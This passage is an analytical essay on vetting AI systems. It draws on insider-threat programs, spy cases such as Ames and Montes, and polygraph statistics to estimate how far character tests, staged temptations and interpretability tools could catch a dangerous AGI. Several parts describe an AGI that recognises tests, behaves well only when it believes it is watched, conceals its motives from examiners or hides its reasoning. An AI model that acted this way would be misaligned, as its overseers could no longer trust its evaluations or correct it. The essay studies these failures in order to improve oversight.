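In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks a huge collection of classified documents. The following year President Obama ordered every federal agency with classified computer networks to set up an insider-threat program. These programs record what employees look up, copy and print on those networks. Analysts combine this information with personnel records, security reports and tips from colleagues. If an employee gets a bad performance review and then starts downloading files unrelated to the job, an analyst may notice both events, while a manager or network administrator would have seen only one.

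Many programs draw on the "critical path" model of Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*. They reviewed past cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence, and found that risk tended to build up in four steps:

- **Predisposition.** The person arrives with a weakness, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. John Walker had joined the Navy after an arrest for burglary, when a judge let him choose between enlistment and jail.
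- **Stress.** A setback at work, a death in the family or a shortage of money makes the weakness worse. In a 2010 study, 92 percent of insiders had gone through at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government.
- **Concerning behavior.** The person quarrels with colleagues, breaks security rules or travels abroad without reporting it. In one set of computer-related cases, 80 percent of offenders had already come to their organization's attention.
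- **Poor response.** Managers ignore the behavior or make it worse. One company's chief information officer hacked into its systems years after it dismissed him, and blamed the humiliating way in which security staff had treated him.

Manning's case fits all four steps. Manning had a long history of psychological problems and ties to hackers, and had trouble in the Army from the start. A supervisor recommended a discharge, and psychological advice was against sending Manning to a war zone, but the Army sent Manning anyway. After a violent episode and a demotion, the Army took away Manning's weapon but not access to classified files.

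The model is useful to managers because it implies that they can intervene before a troubled employee does anything serious, and that they should think carefully about how they dismiss people. In 31 percent of insider attacks on banks and financial firms, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the plan beforehand.

Shaw and Sellers's research is much less useful for predicting who will become a spy, because it started with known offenders and looked back at their lives. Plenty of loyal employees also get bad reviews, drink too much or argue with their bosses. In an agency of 100,000, if one loyal employee in ten showed such behavior, managers would have to look into about 10,000 harmless people. Shaw and Sellers say that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever do harm, and that the ability to predict who will is "not well established".

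They also write that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit such acts. That may describe the disgruntled employee better than the committed agent. Kendall Myers and his wife seem to have seen spying for Cuba as a shared adventure, and they were disciplined enough to keep it up for decades. A dangerous AGI might have even less in common with the employees in this model. It wouldn't drink or worry about a mortgage, and if its motives came from its training, it might be dangerous from the first day, without any visible decline.

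### Were the signs absent, hidden or ignored?

The official reviews that usually follow a major betrayal often find that somebody had seen a warning. Four American cases show how much the circumstances can vary.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. He betrayed many of the CIA's Soviet sources, and at least ten of them were executed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. But he had a serious drinking problem and a record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined the CIA, as Shaw and Sellers note. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that year, according to the Senate intelligence committee's 1994 review. Ames had attributed the money to his wife's wealthy family, and investigators took years to establish where it really came from. The FBI arrested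 him in 1994. Ames hid his meetings with the Soviets but did not hide his drinking or spending, and the CIA knew about both but followed them up far too slowly.

Ana Montes was much harder to catch. Before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, she and Velazquez traveled to Cuba on false passports for training, which included practice polygraph tests (Herbig). She passed a real one in 1994. She spied out of conviction and took very little money, so her bank account showed nothing suspicious. Shaw and Sellers list her childhood summers in Puerto Rico and her college year in Madrid as possible warning signs, but many loyal Americans have similar histories.

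The best early lead came from a colleague who reported his suspicions about her in 1996. She had reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. An investigator interviewed her, didn't find enough to continue, and closed the matter. The agency and the FBI identified her only years later, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Most of the evidence was hidden. The colleague was right, but an investigator with no reason to doubt her answers could reasonably have thought he was wrong.

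The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

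A panel of psychiatrists and other experts examined Ivins's medical records and reported in 2011 that his long history of serious psychological problems should have kept him from getting a clearance. In 2000 he had told a counselor about a plan to poison a young woman. Ivins had not been open with the Army about his history, but officials could have obtained his records if they had asked. The panel knew the FBI's conclusion when it read the records, which may have made the danger look more obvious than it was at the time.

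Jack Teixeira, a young computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. His colleagues had noticed warning signs and understood some of them quite well. According to the Air Force inspector general's review, members of his unit had seen him reading intelligence reports that he didn't need for his job, and once taking notes. Supervisors told him to stop but left his access in place. A few people knew more and deliberately didn't report all of it, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. The inspector general thought that a full report could have ended the leaks months earlier. Teixeira's clearance investigation had also turned up threatening remarks he made in high school, but no one had told his unit.

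Better character tests would have done little to stop Teixeira. His unit needed people willing to report a colleague, and supervisors willing to take away his access before they were certain he had done anything serious. More reporting would have helped less against Montes, because she gave her colleagues little to report. An AGI developer could try to prevent failures like those in Teixeira's unit by deciding in advance who must act on a warning and how quickly, but this would not catch a system that hid its motives as well as Montes did.

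### Should anyone judge these programs by their failures?

Defenders of vetting can point out that the public hears about its failures far more often than its successes. Agencies rarely announce that they have turned down an applicant or moved an employee away from sensitive work. Vetting also probably deters some people with something to hide from applying. Shriver's case is a rare public success, and Herbig thinks the CIA had probably seen through his lies well before his final interviews. About a quarter of the offenders in her most recent group were caught before they could pass on anything, though some of the credit belongs to FBI investigations and stings.

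Major betrayals seem to be rare. Herbig's 67 most recent offenders began their crimes over a period of 26 years, or fewer than three a year, while millions of Americans held clearances. The number may be low because vetting stops many spies, because few people want to spy, or because many spies are never caught. Nobody has given secrets to a large group of unvetted people to find out which explanation matters most. Vetting doesn't stop everyone, since every branch of the US military and the major intelligence agencies have had serious insider cases, as a speaker on an *Insider Threats Panel* (2017) pointed out.

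The programs probably do more good against ordinary problems than against spies. Continuous vetting can alert an agency to an arrest or a debt that the employee never reported, and reliability programs take people off nuclear duty when they are drinking heavily or seriously ill. These benefits would be worth less to an AGI developer, who has more to fear from a patient deceiver.

Limits on access protect against people whom vetting has missed. Someone with a clearance may see a secret at that level only if they need it for a particular job. The military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, so a technician who has fooled every doctor and commander still works beside a colleague who knows the correct procedure and can raise the alarm.

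These limits fail when organizations apply them loosely. Teixeira maintained computer systems, which gave him access to far more intelligence than his job required. A two-person rule also fails when the second person is an accomplice. Two copies of the same AGI would check each other poorly, since they would share any flaw.

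## How accurate would a character test have to be?

Aldrich Ames and Ana Montes both passed polygraph tests while they were spying. Any imperfect test lets some spies through, so two failures don't show how good a test is. How much to trust someone who passes depends on how accurate the test is, how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails, and how common spies are among the candidates. The same arithmetic applies to an AGI, with much worse results if dangerous candidates are common.

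### The evidence on the polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure during questioning, on the theory that lying causes physical arousal. The best-known review of the evidence is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee found 57 studies good enough to use. All tested people about a specific incident, usually a mock crime staged by the researchers. Only four came close to screening, by adding more general questions.

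The National Research Council committee measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the polygraph than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in seven studies of real cases, but results varied widely. In laboratory studies where about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the polygraph caught anywhere from 43 to 100 percent of the liars. The committee thought even the medians were probably too high, because laboratory conditions are unusually uniform and examiners in real cases often know something about the evidence before they read the chart.

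Screening is harder than investigating a crime because the questions are vaguer. Someone asked about a particular missing file knows whether he took it, but a loyal employee asked whether he has ever given away classified information may react because he once failed to wrap a report properly. Officials also disagreed about what counted as a correct result. Of the first 2,000 people in the Department of Energy's screening program, 85 had suspicious charts, and examiners cleared all of them after they admitted to something minor. If the test is meant to find spies, these were 85 false alarms, yet some officials took them as proof of the test's accuracy (a confusion that the National Research Council describes at length). An AGI developer would likewise have to decide beforehand which faults count as dangerous, or nobody could measure the test's accuracy.

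The committee was especially worried about countermeasures. Examiners usually compare a person's reactions to important questions with reactions to less important ones. Liars can try to pass by strengthening their reactions to the less important questions, for instance by biting their tongues, pressing their toes against the floor or imagining something exciting. In several experiments, mostly by one group of researchers, brief training in such tricks made liars much harder to catch. The committee found no research on people with strong motives and long training, such as foreign agents. It pointed out that an airport scanner could also look excellent in trials if nobody tried to disguise a weapon. A character test may likewise look accurate if developers have tried it only on AIs that weren't trying to beat it.

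Newer research hasn't changed the assessment of polygraphs much. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concluded that the quality of studies had hardly improved and that the committee's main conclusions still stood. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the polygraph was right about 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones. But the researchers had excluded five of the 39 examinations because the examiner noticed countermeasures. The US government still relies on the polygraph. *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* (Schneid, 2026) describes its recent use in a search for a leaker.

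### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The committee illustrated screening with a hypothetical agency that has 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the committee expected in practice. The agency can set a "suspicious" threshold, which fails people on fairly weak signs of deception, or a "friendly" one, which fails them only on much stronger signs.

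| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the suspicious threshold, 1,606 people fail, and the agency has to find the 8 spies among them. At the friendly threshold, only 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The friendly test classifies about 99.5 percent of people correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without any test would be correct for about 99.9 percent.

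The problem remains even with the polygraph profession's own figures. *Scientific Basis for Polygraph Testing* puts the average accuracy of screening tests that cover several topics at 85 percent. If the tests were equally accurate for spies and loyal employees, about 1,500 loyal employees would still fail.

Before the test, each employee has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. Among the 8,394 who pass at the suspicious threshold, 2 are spies, or about 0.024 percent. Passing therefore makes an employee only about four times less likely to be a spy, and the staff who pass are safe mainly because spies are rare. At the friendly threshold, passing lowers the chance only to 0.08 percent. Yet the National Research Council found that security officials widely believed anyone who passes is "cleared", and it warned agencies not to relax their other precautions.

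The general form of this calculation is Bayes' rule. Let D mean that a candidate is dangerous and S that it is safe, and let P(pass | D) be the chance that a dangerous candidate passes. The share of all candidates that are dangerous and also pass can be worked out in two ways. One can start with the share that are dangerous and multiply by their chance of passing, or start with the share that pass and multiply by their chance of being dangerous. The answers must be equal:

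P(pass) × P(D | pass) = P(D) × P(pass | D)

Those who pass are either dangerous or safe, so P(pass) is the sum of the two groups. Dividing both sides by it gives Bayes' rule:

P(D | pass) = P(D) × P(pass | D) ÷ [P(D) × P(pass | D) + P(S) × P(pass | S)]

The chance that a candidate who passes is dangerous equals the number of dangerous candidates who pass divided by the total number who pass. For the spies, this is (0.001 × 0.2) ÷ (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.84), or about 0.00024. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2 ÷ 0.84, or roughly a quarter, whatever the odds were before.

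### The same test on an AGI

Suppose a character test for AGIs worked as well as this imaginary polygraph, catching 80 percent of dangerous candidates and failing 16 percent of safe ones. If half of 10,000 candidates were dangerous, the test would pass 1,000 dangerous candidates and 4,200 safe ones, so about 19 percent of those that passed would be dangerous. If 90 percent were dangerous, it would pass 1,800 dangerous candidates and 840 safe ones, so about 68 percent of those that passed would be dangerous.

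Nobody knows the true base rate, because nobody has built a brain-like AGI. The main argument for a high rate is Byrnes's claim that a brain-like AGI will be ruthless unless someone designs its reward function well, which nobody yet knows how to do. The optimist in his dialogue *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* replies that practically none of the minds we have met, human or artificial, are ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes answers that minds don't appear at random, and that the kind of algorithm matters. He is right that the rate among people or chatbots may not apply to a brain-like AGI.

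The rate could be much lower if developers managed to copy the drives behind human kindness. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's optimist says Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. But copied drives can go wrong in new ways. Byrnes thinks people recognize whom to care about partly from innate cues such as faces, gaits and the sound of speech. An AGI with the wrong cues might care as little about humans as most humans care about bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

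Most people would probably guess that the rate is low. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that kindness seems natural to people because of their own social drives. If he is right, their guess is weak evidence about a machine that may lack those drives. Byrnes expects ruthless AI by default, but he acknowledges that even most people who worry about AI don't.

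### Rejecting more candidates

A developer could make the test safer by failing candidates on weaker evidence. An agency can do this only to a limited extent, because each false alarm may end a loyal employee's career and lose the agency a skilled worker. The committee noted that false alarms matter less when an organization hasn't yet trained the person and can easily find someone else. They may matter still less for an AGI, if the developer loses only the cost of a training run.

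The committee assumed that the scores of liars and truthful people follow two overlapping bell curves of the same width. On that assumption, a test with an index of 0.90 that is set to catch 99 percent of dangerous candidates also fails roughly 70 percent of safe ones. The table shows the probability that a candidate that passes is dangerous.

| Dangerous before testing | Dangerous after a pass, if the test catches 80% | Dangerous after a pass, if the test catches 99% |
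|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 19% | 3% |
| 90% | 68% | 23% |

The developer would have to train about six candidates on average to get one that passes the tougher test if the base rate is one half, and about 25 if it is 90 percent. That may be affordable if training is cheap, as Byrnes assumes in the *Notes*. But he also assumes that rival groups would have their own AGI within a year or two, perhaps months, so a developer whose first 20 candidates had failed would be under pressure to lower the standard.

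Even a 3 percent chance of danger is high for a system that may gain enormous power. Suppose the developer wants the chance to be no more than one in 1,000, starting from a base rate of one half. A test with an index of 0.90 would then have to reject about 249 of every 250 safe candidates, and the result would depend on the bell curves holding at extreme scores, where nobody has checked them. To meet the same target while still passing 84 percent of safe candidates, a test could pass only about one in 1,200 dangerous ones.

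It would be very hard to show that a test was that good. Even if a developer gave it to 1,000 AGIs known to be dangerous and all of them failed it, the test might still miss one in 400. To be 95 percent confident that it missed no more than one in 1,200, the developer would need about 3,600 AGIs known to be dangerous, and all of them would have to fail. Those AGIs would also have to be dangerous in the way the developer fears, and as skilled at hiding it.

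A high pass rate means little unless we know what share of dangerous candidates the test catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97 percent pass rate on a test that catches 60 percent of problems with the same rate on a test that catches 99 percent. Suppose that 97 of 100 candidates pass and that safe candidates never fail. If the test catches 60 percent of dangerous candidates, the three failures suggest that there were about five dangerous candidates, so two of the 97 that passed are probably dangerous. If it catches 99 percent, probably none of them are.

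### Trying again until something passes

These figures assume that each candidate takes the test once. If a developer allows up to five attempts, and the result of each attempt is independent of the others, a dangerous candidate with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once. Nearly all the safe candidates will pass too. If half the candidates are dangerous, about 40 percent of the AGIs that pass will be dangerous, compared with 19 percent if each had only one attempt.

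It is better to discard an AGI that fails and train a new one. If the candidates' characters are independent of one another, the one that passes is no more likely to be dangerous than if it had been tested first. But candidates from the same laboratory will have a lot in common. In the extreme case, a project's design makes either all of its candidates dangerous or none. If the developer thinks both equally likely, a pass by the first candidate on the test that catches 99 percent leaves about a 3 percent chance of danger. If ten candidates fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is slightly over one half, because a dangerous design is much more likely than a safe one to produce ten failures in a row. Anyone judging the eleventh candidate would therefore need to know that the other ten had failed.

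Retraining the same AGI until it passes is riskier still, because it may be easier to teach a dangerous AGI to pass than to make it safe. If training taught every dangerous candidate to pass, a pass would be no evidence of safety, and the chance of danger would return to the base rate. Tinkering with designs in a simbox carries a similar risk.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives some idea of how this could happen. It studied language models that had learned to give harmful or otherwise bad answers. Another AI graded their answers from 0 to 100, and anything below 30 counted as misaligned. Further training to make the models more consistent reduced the number of misaligned answers in nearly all of 75 runs. But the training mostly removed borderline answers, with grades between 20 and 40, and had less effect on the worst ones. A developer who looked only at the share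 of misaligned answers would have seen a clear improvement. These models weren't trying to fool anyone, so the result shows only that a better score can leave the most serious problems in place.

Developers can keep some tests out of training and use them only at the end. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that some measures of good character are more useful in training and others in reserve, because a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on the measures it hasn't trained on. A reserved test loses some of its value each time the developer changes the design in response to the results, because the design becomes partly fitted to the test.

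### Adding more tests

Several moderately good tests can together be as accurate as one very good test, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons. If two independent tests each catch 80 percent of dangerous candidates, only 4 percent of dangerous candidates will pass both, compared with about 71 percent of safe ones. If half of all candidates are dangerous, the chance that a candidate who passes is dangerous falls from 19 percent with one test to about 5 percent with two, and a third independent test would lower it to about 1 percent.

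But suppose that the 20 percent of dangerous candidates that passed the first test did so because they could work out what the examiners wanted. The same skill may get them through an interview, a questionnaire and a staged temptation. If it does, and safe candidates go on failing by chance, a second test removes 16 percent of the remaining safe candidates and none of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous candidates among those that pass then rises from 19 percent to about 22 percent, though a developer who counted tests passed would think the group had become safer.

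Agreement among examiners can be misleading for the same reason. The committee pointed out that if all examiners follow the same wrong scoring rule, they will agree more without being more accurate. It thought combining the polygraph with other methods might work in theory, but found no serious studies of the idea.

It also matters which candidates get a second test. Doctors often follow a cheap screening test with a more accurate one, as when they order a biopsy after a suspicious mammogram. The biopsy clears many healthy patients who got a false alarm, but patients whose cancer the mammogram missed don't get one. Security agencies that used polygraphs mostly did the same, looking further only into people who failed. A developer who is mainly afraid of accepting a dangerous AGI would have to put most of its effort into retesting the candidates that passed.

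### Ten thousand employees or ten thousand copies

An agency with 10,000 employees, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being a spy, will have 10 spies on average. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one AGI that has a 0.1 percent chance of being dangerous will also have 10 dangerous workers on average. But the agency will almost certainly have around 10, while the company has a 99.9 percent chance of having none and a 0.1 percent chance of having 10,000.

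Which of these is worse depends on how much harm one bad actor can do alone. If a single traitor could cause the catastrophe, the agency would be in more danger, because it almost certainly has one and the company probably doesn't. But most organizations try to prevent any one person from doing that much damage, and their precautions depend on most people being loyal. Under a two-person rule, the chance that two randomly chosen employees are both spies is about one in a million, while the chance that two copies of the AGI are both dangerous is one in 1,000, the same as for one copy. If the AGI is dangerous, so are the copies in every other post, including the auditors and the security staff.

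The results look worse for a more realistic AGI. If half of such AGIs were dangerous and the test caught 99 percent of them, the company would have about a 3 percent chance that all 10,000 of its workers were dangerous.

Using several different AGIs would make it less likely that they all fail together, but more likely that at least one is dangerous. If ten AGIs each had an independent 3 percent chance of being dangerous, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one was. Using ten would be worthwhile only if the others could stop a dangerous one. The AGIs would also have to differ in reward function or upbringing, since otherwise they might share the same flaw.

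One advantage of copies is that if the company catches one deliberately betraying it, it has strong evidence against all the others, whereas the agency learns little about its other employees when it catches a spy. The company can then shut down every copy, as long as it finds out while that is still possible.

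## Is an AGI easier or harder to examine than a person?

Copying an AGI would put any flaw in its character into every post at once, but it would also let examiners test the AGI thousands of times without its remembering any of the tests. They could also read the code behind its drives, look up any moment of its upbringing and observe its internal activity. Personnel departments can do none of this with human candidates. But an AGI would have no career to check, and it might be much cleverer than its examiners.

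### Drives and upbringing on file

The developers of a brain-like AGI could read its reward function, because they wrote it, whereas an employer can only guess at an applicant's innate drives. A small team could read the whole function if it were about as long as the human one, which Byrnes guesses in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to describe fully. Cannell thinks that estimate sounds reasonable.

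Working out its effects would be harder. Byrnes mentions evidence that the human brainstem has an innate face detector, which responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. When a baby sees this pattern, it is usually a face. If an AGI's code contained the same rule, a reviewer might not foresee that it would also respond to electrical sockets. The rule's effect on the AGI's character would depend on what the AGI encountered while growing up.

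If the developers had recorded everything an AGI thought and did, they would have a fuller record than any security investigator has of a person. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell wants judges to be able to search an agent's past thoughts and actions and compare them with those of other agents. If an adult AGI turned out callous, they could trace when the callousness began and check whether an agent with the same drives but a different upbringing also became callous. Nobody could read the whole record, though, so the judges would need programs to search it and would have to know what to look for.

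### Testing loyalty on copies

Before Cannell's proposal, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) discussed testing a mind by copying it. The minds in question were emulations, which are software models that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do its owner's work. An organization could save an emulation's state, make copies from it, and put them through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while inspecting their software. Because every copy starts with the same motives, the results would also apply to an untested copy that got the job. Unlike the users of a simbox, Shulman's examiners would test a duplicate of the mind they meant to employ.

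The emulation might change with experience, so Shulman suggests deleting each copy after a limited time and starting a fresh one from the saved state. He adds that an employer could save the emulation when it was rested and working at its best, and use only copies of that state. Examiners then wouldn't have to worry about how it behaved after a sleepless week, as long as no working copy ever had one.

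The scheme needs emulations that accept deletion. Much of Shulman's paper is about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will die for the group's aims. He expects economic competition to favor them, and he finds this alarming as well as useful. In his example, either of two powers can destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Those losses would horrify ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard them as no worse than the normal deletion and replacement of its members.

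Willingness to die for the group also makes the tests harder to interpret. A selfish copy that expects to be deleted this evening has little to lose by misbehaving, while a copy loyal to its twins has a reason to behave perfectly, so that one of them gets the job. The examiners would need to know which kind of copy they had before they could interpret its good behavior, and that is part of what they are trying to find out.

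Shulman hoped that people would shape the first emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation. He feared that companies would later adopt software changes that raised output at some risk of insanity or altered values, because any company that refused would fall behind. Examiners could at least ask an emulated person's colleagues about the human life that person had lived, whereas a brain-like AGI trained from scratch would have no such life or colleagues.

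### One job applicant and 10,000 copies

Suppose an employer leaves $100 in an open drawer and sends a job applicant into the room alone, and the applicant doesn't take it. This is mildly reassuring, but even someone who steals half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The employer can't repeat the test many times, because a second open drawer would look odd and a third would reveal the test.

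A developer could run the same scene 10,000 times on copies of an AGI, starting each from the same saved state so that every copy sees the drawer for the first time. If the AGI steals with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no thefts in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives a 5 percent chance of a clean record is 95 percent for one run and about 0.03 percent for 10,000. So a clean record over 10,000 runs would nearly rule out an AGI that stole more than three times in 10,000 under those conditions.

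Exact repetition could be worthless, because identical copies that receive identical inputs, including any random numbers, will all do the same thing. The developer should therefore vary the scene. The drawer could hold $100 or $10,000, its owner could be rich or poor, a camera could be present or absent, and there could be someone convenient to blame or nobody. That makes 16 combinations, with 625 runs of each. To measure the effect of the camera, the developer can compare the 5,000 runs with a camera to the 5,000 without one. Whenever a copy steals, the developer can also restart it from just before the theft and change one detail at a time until it leaves the money alone.

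The table gives invented results for three AGIs.

| What the AGI is like | Thefts in 5,000 runs with a camera | Thefts in 5,000 runs without a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Values honesty | 0 | 0 |
| Fears getting caught, and believes the scene is real | 4 | 1,300 |
| Would steal, but takes every run for a test | 0 | 0 |

The experiment easily exposes an AGI that is only afraid of getting caught. Byrnes's optimist made the same comparison when he asked whether Byrnes was honest out of pride or out of fear, but an examiner of people can hardly ever make it properly. The experiment measures how one character responds to a range of temptations. It does not measure how common dishonesty is among AGIs, because all 10,000 copies count as a single candidate. Research on integrity tests, by contrast, covers thousands of people but gathers only a little evidence about each.

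Tests would still miss very rare failures. If the AGI steals once in 100,000 opportunities, 10,000 test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of including a theft. But if 100 million copies each met one such opportunity a day, they would commit about 1,000 thefts a day.

An AGI that assumes every run is a test is a more serious problem, because its record is identical to an honest AGI's. Both were certain to steal nothing, so by Bayes' rule the result doesn't change the odds between them, and neither would another million runs.

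Repetition helps if the AGI sometimes mistakes a test for real life. If it independently made that mistake in 1 percent of 10,000 runs, it would behave as it would in real life about 100 times, and the developer would almost certainly see it steal. But it may recognize the tests by something they all have in common, such as the quality of the simulation or its own knowledge that developers stage temptations. If there is a 1 percent chance that the whole set-up deceives it, running the test 10,000 times does not raise that chance.

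The AGI doesn't even have to be sure it is being tested. Suppose the money is worth 1 unit to it, and the job it would lose by failing a test is worth 1,000. It has reason to leave the money alone unless the chance of a test is below about one in 1,001. If it knew its developers staged 10,000 temptations for every real one, and it couldn't tell them apart, it would therefore behave in the real one too. This prevents thefts, but fear of a test will stop working when the opportunity is worth more than the job or is too large for any developer to have staged.

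### Reading the candidate's thoughts

If an AGI knows it is being examined, its thoughts may reveal more than its conduct. Cannell counts on agents having an inner monologue that judges can read. He would also use debugging tools to find the circuits in which an agent represents what others want. He mainly wants to build these circuits into the next agent, but a judge could also examine them to see whether knowing that a neighbor was hungry affected the agent's decision about the grain.

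Byrnes thinks both ideas are worth pursuing but doesn't expect either to guarantee anything. He would try to make the AGI think in words as much as possible. But he describes himself as somewhat verbal, and his own inner monologue is full of made-up terms that mean something only to him. The same words also accompany very different thoughts. If an examiner found "the usual arrangement" in an AGI's monologue just before it closed the drawer, they might not know what the phrase meant.

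The reasoning that language models write out before answering is something like an inner monologue, but it is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

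Interpretability researchers try to read a network's internal activity directly, in the form of long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into English using two copies of the model under examination. One copy learns to turn an activation into a passage of English, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the passage alone. Both copies score better the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, so the passage has to carry information about the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the translations reveal little early in training but become more informative as it continues.

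Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed suspicions of being tested that the model hadn't expressed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave it to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the translations did better than those without, sometimes even when they couldn't see the training data that had caused the problem. This is fairly direct evidence that reading activations can help an examiner, though a deliberately installed fault may be easier to find than one an AGI has developed and learned to hide.

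*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* points out that the translations can contain false claims and that they change with the layer of the network the examiner reads, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations, which could teach it to satisfy the reader. Using copies of a brain-like AGI as translators would raise a further worry, because the copies would start out with the candidate's own mind and training rewards them for rebuilding activations accurately, not directly for telling humans the truth.

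Other methods can also find meaning where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks whose connections are still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. Before trusting a tool that finds kindness in an AGI, an examiner should try it on an untrained network.

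In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that networks are much less tangled than researchers had come to believe. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, make 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. He thinks people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of connections. But knowing what each neuron responds to is only a start toward predicting whether the whole network would betray someone given the chance.

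The large laboratories have scaled back their aim of fully understanding neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026. His team had aimed to explain networks completely, and now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior the model never puts into words. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a recent improvement to one tool, the Jacobian lens, which now more reliably finds the concepts a model is using partway through a computation.

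In screening, finding a problem can tell the examiner much more than finding none. Henry (2026) notes in *Whatever the Odds* that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment but thinks that failing to find any "tells us little". Suppose an interpretability tool flags half of all dangerous AGIs and never flags a safe one. If half the candidates are dangerous, a positive result proves that a candidate is dangerous, while a clean result only lowers the chance of danger from 50 percent to 33 percent. Nobody yet knows what share of dangerous AGIs such a tool would flag.

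Reading an AGI's activations has an advantage over staging temptations. An AGI that recognizes a test can easily pass it, for example by not taking money left in a drawer. To fool a good interpretability tool, it would have to keep its real reasons out of the activity that the tool can interpret, which may be much harder.

### What a person gives away

A human interviewer and applicant have similar bodies and a common culture, so the interviewer knows what it is to be tired, hungry or ashamed, and can often tell what the applicant wants without asking. An AGI might have no face, or one that its designers had animated to look friendly. Losing these human cues would hurt lie detection less than one might expect, because people do little better than chance at telling whether strangers are lying even with them.

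The lack of a shared background matters more when examiners have to guess which motives to test for. In a 2021 guest post on the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, compared powerful AI models to "alien employees" whose motives could be strange and hard to anticipate. She illustrates this with a made-up object, the "thneeb". Someone who has seen only red thneebs of one shape will expect the next one to have that shape, whatever its color. Researchers have found that neural networks usually go by color instead, which fits the examples equally well. An AGI might likewise have learned to leave money alone only when it belongs to someone it has met, and its examiners might never think to test it with a stranger's money.

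A new AGI would also have no record in the real world. Human candidates for high office have usually held a smaller post in the same world, where they could have cheated the same kinds of people, and investigators can ask a former boss how they behaved when trusted with responsibility. A simulated childhood would provide a far more complete record than any personnel file, but it would contain no instance of the AGI holding real power.

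### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Cotra's best-known comparison illustrates the difference in ability between the examiner and the candidate. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it and to act as a parent. The child has no trusted adult to help and can't see résumés or call references. The applicants include Saints, who really want to help; Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run; and Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes.

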